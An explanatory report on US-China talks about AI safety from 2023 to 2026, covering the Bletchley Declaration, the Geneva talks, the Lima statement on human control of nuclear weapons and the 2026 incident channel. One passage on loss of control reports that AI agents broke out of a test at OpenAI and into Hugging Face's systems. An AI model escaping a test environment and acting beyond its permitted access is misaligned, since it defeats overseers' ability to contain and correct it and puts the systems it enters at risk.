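# US-China cooperation on AI safety since 2023

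## Who talks to whom, and about which risks?

The United States and China have the two most advanced AI industries in the world, and each government wants its own to lead. Since late 2023, their officials have also met on and off to discuss AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

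When Fox News asked President Donald Trump in May 2026 whether he and Xi might agree on guardrails for AI, he said this was hard "when we are competing with each other", but added that "we want to have some guardrails", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the talks on the American side, sees less of a contradiction between competition and cooperation. He said that same month that the two countries would work out practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, whichever is ahead in AI. At a gala in New York on 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said he wanted to show how two great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership,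 according to the Chinese translation in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

### The risks on the table

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Concern about cyber attacks brought the two governments back to the subject in 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, then a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), had found previously unknown flaws in software. Whoever finds such a flaw first can fix it or use it to break in. Anthropic also said it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point for the push to restart talks. Another fear is that someone with little training could use a model's guidance to make or spread a pathogen. When Anthropic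 released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, to the public in June, it added safeguards to block sensitive questions about biology as well as cybersecurity.

An AI accident is harm that nobody intended. MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind invented facts, defective code and mistaken recommendations that lead to catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company might install control software written by a model, and a fault that no engineer noticed could cut the power to a city.

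Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The nearest thing to a real example came in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at the American company OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a commentary citing the break-in as a reason for the two governments to keep talking. The episode was limited, but people worry that a more capable system could behave the same way and that nobody could regain control of it.

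Military escalation is the danger that AI turns a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, before people can step in. For instance, software that reads radar data might mistake a missile test for an attack and recommend a strike to commanders who have minutes to decide. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, proposed human control over nuclear weapons as the urgent topic for future talks. The question has since widened beyond nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

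Specialists disagree about how many risks one set of talks should cover. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to draw red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think that asks too much of two governments that trust each other so little. They would start with a short list of technical problems (cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, unreliable systems), which leaves out military escalation. The governments have not settled the matter in public. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an "incident" when it announced the channel.

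### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English-language writing on AI, "safety" mostly concerns harm that is unintended or comes from the system itself, while "security" concerns deliberate attack, such as hacking, the theft of a model or a threat to the state. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either or both. Chinese regulators also use the word when they require companies to keep politically unwelcome content out of a model's answers. Translators have to pick one English word, which can mislead readers.

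If "safety" appears in an American document and "security" in a Chinese one, that is poor evidence of a disagreement, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called on both countries to guard against "security risks of artificial intelligence" and to make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to the English text of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). An American reader could easily take "security risks" to mean espionage or weapons, but the usual Chinese phrase, *anquan fengxian*, can also mean "safety risks", and the words about human control suggest that Xi had at least some of those in mind. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers saw a change of priorities that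 a Chinese translation could hide, because the old and new names can be identical in Chinese.

A second source of confusion arose in September 2026. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now calls the technology as a whole "super intelligence", or "SI". Elsewhere, superintelligence normally means a system far more capable than any human, which is not what the two governments set up a dialogue about. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to the new name, but the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own English list of the summit's results.

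### Tracks and texts

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, who can commit their governments and so tend to stay close to positions their superiors have cleared. Track 2 talks involve outside experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers, who cannot commit anyone but can try out ideas that no minister would yet defend. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, with the officials often attending in a personal capacity.

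The meetings in Geneva in May 2024 and New York in September 2026 were track 1. On track 2, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have worked together since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Their work began more than four years before officials of the two countries first met to discuss AI risks.

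Official summaries of a meeting deserve as much attention as who attended. After most meetings, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, which the other side need not have approved. Each readout reflects what that government wants the public to hear, so two readouts of the same conversation can differ a good deal. In its readout of the Geneva meeting, the US raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", while China used its own to object to US restrictions on its AI sector.

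A fact sheet is also one-sided, but it lists results, and its writers are usually promoting something. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) includes the phrase "a massive victory" in its first sentence. Orbitax's *Trump Administration Issues Factsheet on Trade Deal with China* dates that deal to 30 October 2025 and the fact sheet to 1 November.

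A joint statement is a single text that both governments have agreed and published. The two countries showed they can produce one in May 2025, when they issued what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) describes as their first on trade in many years. They issued none on AI after Geneva. In September 2026 they again released separate texts, though this time the drafting was plainly coordinated. The two passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word. Apart from "SI" and "AI", the main discrepancy is that the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese promised it "in" November. Matching texts are stronger evidence of a shared understanding than two ordinary readouts, although neither government has endorsed the other's version.

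The United States and China have no treaty or other agreement on AI safety that binds them under international law. The best-known result of their talks, the 2024 affirmation that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is not binding. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that each country had its own reasons for this restraint and did not make its policy depend on the other's; the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They published hours before the White House released its fact sheet, but a fact sheet does not create a formal agreement. A memorandum of understanding is more formal than a statement because both sides sign it, but it usually has no legal force. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude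 one on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

### Who speaks for each government

Under President Joe Biden, the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy inside the White House, led the Geneva talks jointly with the State Department. Tarun Chhabra represented the White House and Seth Center represented the State Department. The Commerce Department also mattered because it housed the US AI Safety Institute and ran the export controls, which at the time required a licence to supply China with advanced chips or the tools to make them.

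The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in Geneva, with support from the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs reads this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks chiefly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, and say this is why the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

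In 2026 both governments moved AI talks to their economic teams. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator. *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (张, 2026) lists the two men as heads of delegation in New York on 20 September, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. China's Commerce Ministry then described the session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times put it in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism. Although trade negotiators were now handling AI, the Americans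 kept chip controls out of their proposal for an alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other offices are also involved in the new dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry was the first to announce it, in May. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

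The new arrangement at least pairs officials of similar influence who already know each other. It is less clear whether they have the right people supporting them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' goodwill produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the follow-up. It also identifies a particular American weakness, which is that senior officials turn over when the administration changes. Few members of the team that went to Geneva were still in government to brief the team that went to New York.

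### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | The United States, China and other governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain | RSIS |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to government talks on AI | RSIS |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI without a vote | RSIS |
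| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI risks, in Geneva | RSIS |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Geopolitechs |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi reach a trade deal in South Korea | Orbitax |
| 14 May 2026 | Xi receives Trump in Beijing for a visit at which they agree to start an AI dialogue | MacCarthy and Schonander |
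| 19 May 2026 | China's Foreign Ministry announces the dialogue | Geopolitechs |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York, and the US proposes an incident alert system | Stanciuc |
| 23–26 September 2026 | Xi pays a state visit to the United States, and both governments announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel | Xinhua |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speaks in New York about plans for the channel | EconoTimes |
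| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Xinhua |

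## What did the two countries promise in 2023, and what came of the Geneva talks?

In November 2023, the United States and China made two imprecise promises about AI within two weeks of each other. They made the first with more than two dozen other governments at a summit in Britain, and the second to each other in California. When officials met in Geneva six months later, the two governments had different ideas of what they had agreed to discuss.

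### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no signatures. It ends with a list of the 28 countries represented, including China and the United States but not Russia, and the European Union. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

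The governments wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the "frontier" of AI. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time, along with some narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. They did not specify a model size or test score at which the frontier begins.

The governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" rather than "loss of control". Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what people actually want. They said that these issues, like deliberate misuse, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They thought part of the problem was that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. So by November 2023 the Chinese and American governments had both accepted in writing that people might fail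 to control advanced AI and that the consequences could be terrible. The governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, but did not mention weapons or armed forces.

The declaration imposes hardly any duties. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "resolve" and "encourage", and they qualify the sentences that call for action with "as appropriate" or a reference to national circumstances. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They also promised to support a network of safety researchers, while leaving each country to write its own policies. They used their firmest language for companies, stating that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. A government could comply with the declaration without ever testing a model,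 reporting an accident or delaying a release.

The United States discussed principles with China at the summit, but on the second day it discussed testing in a smaller group that did not include China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, none of them Chinese. These governments planned to have new models tested before and after release, and to share the results with one another where it was safe. The British government gave no reason for China's absence, though the text refers to collaboration among governments "with aligned interests".

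### The Woodside summit

Biden and Xi met on 15 November at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. A few days earlier, a South China Morning Post article by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, had raised hopes of a major agreement. Citing two unnamed sources, they reported that the presidents were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

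Specialists were suspicious of the word "ban" because neither country had shown any willingness to bind itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Some thought a looser pledge on nuclear weapons was possible. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit". But even that pledge was harder to reach than it looked. Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, explained that Washington had cut a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its own international declaration on military AI because it did not want the sentence to stop other governments from endorsing the rest.

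Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) made a more modest forecast, which proved accurate. It cited people familiar with the plans, who said the leaders would probably agree to a formal channel on AI, and they did. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives AI one sentence, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments. Neither side's readout mentions drones or nuclear warheads. Biden and Xi did not affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons until a year later, in Lima.

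The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold "government talks on AI", but does not mention risk or safety in connection with them. Xi described AI as an emerging area of common interest, like climate change, and as a field for cooperation, like counternarcotics. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed the press afterward, he put the AI talks under global governance, next to climate, rather than under his separate heading for military and security matters (*Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes*, Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). At the summit, Xi also complained to Biden about export controls, investment screening and sanctions, which he said deprived the Chinese people of "their right to development".

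The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the two texts that month, calling the agreement "a modest deliverable" and finding the Chinese version vaguer. Neither government had settled who would attend the talks or what they would cover, but Biden said at his press conference that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues". By the following May, the White House was describing Woodside as an agreement on the need to convene "government experts", a phrase that is in neither readout. Beijing had agreed to talks between governments, and much of the later American complaint about Geneva stems from that difference.

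### Geneva, 14 May 2024

American officials lowered expectations in the days before the meeting. One told reporters that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official said the two sides would exchange views on technical risks, especially those of advanced systems, and lay a basis for later rounds. The official declined to discuss the chances of a nuclear pledge and said the US would raise its concerns about the Chinese military's use of AI. Other American officials said they would explain how Washington was handling risk at home through voluntary commitments by leading companies and compulsory safety tests, according to Keaten's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024). China's Foreign Ministry instead listed the topics as the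 technology's risks and global governance.

About nine officials from each side then talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans also brought officials from the Commerce Department. Four other Chinese ministries and agencies supported the Foreign Ministry, as did the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi runs.

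The two governments issued separate readouts. The White House published the American one as *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang's department published the Chinese one on its WeChat blog, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated it.

| | American readout (White House) | Chinese readout (translated by Geopolitechs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
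| Subject | Each country's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of the technology, global governance and other issues of concern to each side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| Global rules | Keep building "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; no mention of the UN | The UN should lead, and countries should form a widely accepted framework and standards |
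| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Keep carrying out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

In its text on the Geneva talks, China said both governments recognized that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. Neither government attributed any other finding to both. They had endorsed much more at Bletchley in 2023.

Neither complaint came with details. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what misuse she had in mind. A Chinese analyst who had once practised international law, writing in Geopolitechs, guessed that the concerns were surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the Americans had to raise them with an election coming. The preview for reporters suggests that the Americans also had military uses in mind. The word translated as "pressure"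 in the Chinese protest, *daya* (打压), is closer to "suppression", which the same analyst used in his commentary. He expected Beijing to bring up chip export controls and to tie AI governance to its wider grievance about American efforts to hold back Chinese industry.

Neither readout lists anyone from the Pentagon, China's defence ministry or the People's Liberation Army. Woodside had also restored talks between the two militaries, but that arrangement did not include AI. According to The Japan Times, officials from both countries still spoke in Geneva of their shared wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. They could not work out the practical side, because a commerce official has no authority over the software on a warship and an internet regulator cannot describe where a human being stands in the procedure for launching a missile. The readouts do not support MacCarthy and Schonander's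 claim that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, and the list of attendees makes it unlikely.

China's arms control diplomats normally handle international negotiations on AI, but they did not run the meeting either, as both Geopolitechs and Asia Society note. In Asia Society's view, the department a government puts in charge of such talks signals what it thinks the problem is.

Four people who were in the room later described a worse meeting than the readouts suggest, in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, the Chinese dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic, and the conversation soon turned to export controls. The high hopes don't fit well with what American officials were telling reporters beforehand, and disappointment may have affected how the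 participants remembered the meeting. The part about export controls is easier to believe, because China put its objection in its own readout and Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, had predicted before Woodside that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls".

It is less clear what the Chinese delegates meant by calling the American worries academic, given what their government had endorsed at Bletchley. Two former American officials disagree about their attitude. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that China was sincere. In his account, its leaders were less interested than the Americans in artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, so talk of losing control of one seemed remote from the way they expected to use AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department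 and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was ever so uninterested or so unaware of the risks. He says China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. The Times adds that Beijing has a history of winning concessions in negotiations by claiming to be behind.

If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger should persuade Beijing, and he believes that its sense of urgency has since risen. If Remler is right, more evidence would change little because Beijing already knew of the danger, and the Americans should treat its indifference as a possible bargaining tactic. China's behaviour since then fits Sullivan's account somewhat better. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.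 China would have had little reason to do that work if it saw the subject purely as a bargaining chip. Still, a laboratory's research is weak evidence of what diplomats were instructed to say two years earlier.

### The second round that never came

The analyst at Geopolitechs took the friendly adjectives in the readouts as a sign that there would probably be a second round. For a while he seemed to be right. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August 2024 for two days of talks with Wang Yi. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time", meaning that no date had been set.

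The American account was more cautious. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) lists AI safety among the Woodside commitments on which the two men discussed progress and next steps. Sullivan spoke the next day of "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". A Chinese reporter then asked what Washington hoped to achieve with China before Biden left office in January. According to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan named counternarcotics and contact between the two militaries, then Taiwan, the South China Sea and Chinese support for Russia's defence industry, but did not mention AI.

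Biden left office less than five months later without a second meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls what followed a "two year freeze".

Several former officials and analysts share the earlier complaint that American specialists faced Chinese political officials in Geneva. In The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Rush Doshi, a former Biden official involved in the negotiations, says that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes the same criticism. But Doshi's version is too strong, because the White House's list of the Chinese delegation includes the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. It would be fairer to say that diplomats were in charge and the others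 played a supporting part.

Asia Society spreads the blame more evenly. It says the channel lapsed mainly because both governments staffed it with generalists instead of agencies that could evaluate models. The American delegation, at least at the top, seems to fit this account better than the description of it as a team of specialists, since Chhabra and Center held policy posts, whatever their expertise.

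Singer writes that the Chinese came to get export controls lifted, which would also explain why they sent foreign policy officials. Beijing may since have changed its mind. In July 2026 a source told Quartz (2026) that China now wanted technical engagement on AI more than political talks. Sending the wrong people can explain why the talks had little substance, but not why the two countries didn't change their delegations and meet again that autumn.

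A second explanation is that the two sides wanted incompatible things. Singer says the US rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, under which it would have eased controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Sullivan adds that Chinese officials tend to see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". For Beijing, more talks would then mean discussing American fears without getting closer to American chips. This surely made the talks less attractive to China, but at a meeting in August Wang Yi still accepted a second round of AI talks, while urging the United States to end its "suppression" of Chinese technology.

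The Geopolitechs analyst reported in May 2024 that some Chinese experts believed China was already ahead in regulating AI, because its companies had long had to follow rules on matters such as watermarking and safety evaluation. American accounts of Geneva tend to leave out this view. The United States had no comparable law from Congress, only voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not last beyond the election. The analyst wrote that the Chinese government and Chinese companies therefore had little confidence in America's will or ability to regulate. On that view, there was little reason to hurry to compare safety policies with an administration with only months left in its term.

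The most likely explanation for the gap between August 2024 and January 2025 is that neither government cared enough to find a date. Sullivan told The Times that Xi and Wang had authorised the dialogue out of conviction but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did. His own answer in Beijing suggests that it was not Washington's top priority either. The officials involved may also have been busy with the nuclear statement, which the leaders made in November. A second round would also have had to fit around an American election and then a transition.

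The lack of further talks after January 2025 is easier to explain. Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found the team not "particularly interested". RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, but nobody announced a suspension. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm, with the two governments' AI negotiations centred on chip controls.

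### Was the meeting itself the result?

Some observers thought from the beginning that the Geneva talks should not be judged by whether they produced agreements. The Chinese analyst at Geopolitechs approvingly called them a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue." With relations so tense, he argued, it was already a success that the two countries with the leading AI companies could talk calmly about regulation. RSIS said the meeting set a precedent and could reduce the risk of miscommunication. According to China-US Focus (2024), both governments expressed satisfaction at the chance to exchange views, although they produced no decisions or joint statement.

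The objection to this predates the meeting. Just after Woodside, ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* said that Xi had no interest in substantive cooperation on big issues and that "turning on and off working groups" would not lead to breakthroughs. Talks can also become a routine without substance. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or been derailed by unrelated disputes. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate in August 2024, concluded from Geneva that no grand bargain was in sight and that experts could achieve much more through unofficial channels.

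The lapse of the dialogue weakens the case for Geneva as a precedent. A first meeting is valuable mainly because it makes the next one easier, but the next one took more than two years and a frightening new model to arrange. By then both governments had put different people in charge. The meeting did let each government hear directly what worried the other, which has some value even when the answer is unwelcome. For example, an American official who had expected to discuss runaway AI would have learned that Beijing's first question was about chips.

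The Geneva talks may have helped the negotiations over the nuclear statement issued in Lima later that year, but they did not start them. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. This casts doubt on AI Safety in China's claim that the Geneva dialogue produced the statement.

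## What have they agreed about AI in nuclear and other military decisions?

Biden and Xi last met on 16 November 2024 in Lima, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, which both governments published. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent described a much broader understanding about AI in war, but neither government has put it in writing.

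### The Lima statement

In the American readout of their meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, 2024). China's readout has the same phrase, but there the leaders "stressed" the need (Pekingnology, *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, 2024). Both governments put the sentence in a passage about AI, so the intent is clear. But the sentence itself does not mention AI, and taken literally it would also rule out an automatic launch system with no AI in it.

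The two readouts differ more in the surrounding sentences. The Americans wrote that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither point is in China's readout, but both appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a separate account that the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the next day. So Beijing did accept the broader language, but in the less prominent of its two documents.

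At a briefing straight after the meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was. He said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He worried instead about the "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He said "you need to start somewhere", and that human control was a simple place to start. He hoped it would lead to work on nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, as distinct from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. Nuclear talks between the two countries had stalled by then, Renshaw and Hunnicutt noted in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, so getting China to say anything jointly about nuclear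 weapons was part of the point.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China first made such a statement in Lima, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

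China accepted a narrower commitment, however. The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the three Western governments had also covered the information that reaches a leader and the carrying out of the order. In September 2024 China had declined to endorse a document from a summit in Seoul that contained the broader wording. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed since then, he said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did. The difference in wording suggests that Beijing could accept "the decision" but not "informing and executing". China has never confirmed this, and it may have had other objections to the Seoul document, which dealt with much besides nuclear weapons.

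### From early warning to launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a chain of work, and AI could enter the chain at any point. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. **Sensing.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI could pick out a launch from the background faster than an analyst.
2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, who launched it and where it will land. AI could combine the data and estimate the probability.
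3. **Options.** Staff present the leader with possible responses, which include waiting. AI could draft these and rank them.
4. **Decision.** The leader chooses.
5. **Transmission.** The order goes out over protected links to crews, who check that it is genuine. AI could manage the network, and a fault or intrusion could delay the order or corrupt it.

The Lima statement applies only to the fourth step, so a government could hand the other four to software and still keep its word. Even at the fourth step, the phrase "human control" is loose because neither government has defined it. During a crisis, for example, a leader might switch on a system that would launch missiles by itself if it detected nuclear explosions at home. A lawyer could argue that a human had made the decision some hours before the launch.

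The larger problem is that a person can decide freely and still rely on something false. Suppose a country uses AI to screen satellite data for missile attacks. The software examines 10,000 bursts of heat a year, nearly all of them from tests, forest fires and industrial accidents. It catches 99% of real attacks and raises an alarm for one harmless burst in 1,000, which makes about ten false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about 10,000 to one. But an officer who knows that the software catches 99% of attacks could easily think an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

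A second source normally protects against false alarms. If a ground radar, for unrelated reasons, wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, the two systems will be wrong together about once a century. A double alarm would then have roughly a 9% chance of being real, which is still low but frightening. Suppose instead that a single AI model interprets both feeds, and that a satellite warning makes it more likely to classify a faint radar return as a warhead. The second alarm then adds little information, because it partly depends on the first, but the leader's briefing still shows two confirmations. Another model, which treats the attack as real, ranks immediate retaliation first among the options. If the leader, with perhaps ten minutes to decide, orders a strike, the decision still meets the Lima statement's requirement of human control.

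Something close to the first half of this has happened without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he could see that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He could doubt the warning because he knew how little evidence supported it, which a fluent summary with a confidence score could have hidden from him.

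The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems, lists these dangers as distorted information, short response times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. An enemy or a hacker could also cause such failures on purpose. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that former military officials are among those who fear the "poisoning" of nuclear decision systems with false data. The resolution also cites both the Lima statement and the longer formula of Britain and France.

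All this matters more the faster a country plans to respond. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, which leaves time to discover a false alarm. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, before enemy warheads land. The United States already has that option. If the Pentagon is right, the first three steps, which the two presidents left out, will become more dangerous in China too.

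### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Bessent spoke to CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Within a few minutes, he described their understanding on military AI in three considerably different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that "SI" makes, and in the same sentence that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". According to Reuters, he said a little later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

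The first version would change how armed forces already work. American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without human approval, because a person would be too slow. If humans have to take part in any military decision made with AI, a navy could not let a modern version of that gun fire without approval. The second version would allow this, since shooting down one missile is not a major action.

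The third version is weaker still, because it concerns only the launch of an operation. If a president approved a bombing campaign and software then selected 2,000 buildings to hit, with nobody reviewing the list, the condition would be met because a human was involved at the start. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than the Lima statement's "control", since it covers an officer who clicks "approve" on each target every few seconds.

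The best available account of the understanding is Bessent's television interview, but he was speaking off the cuff and it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty. Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

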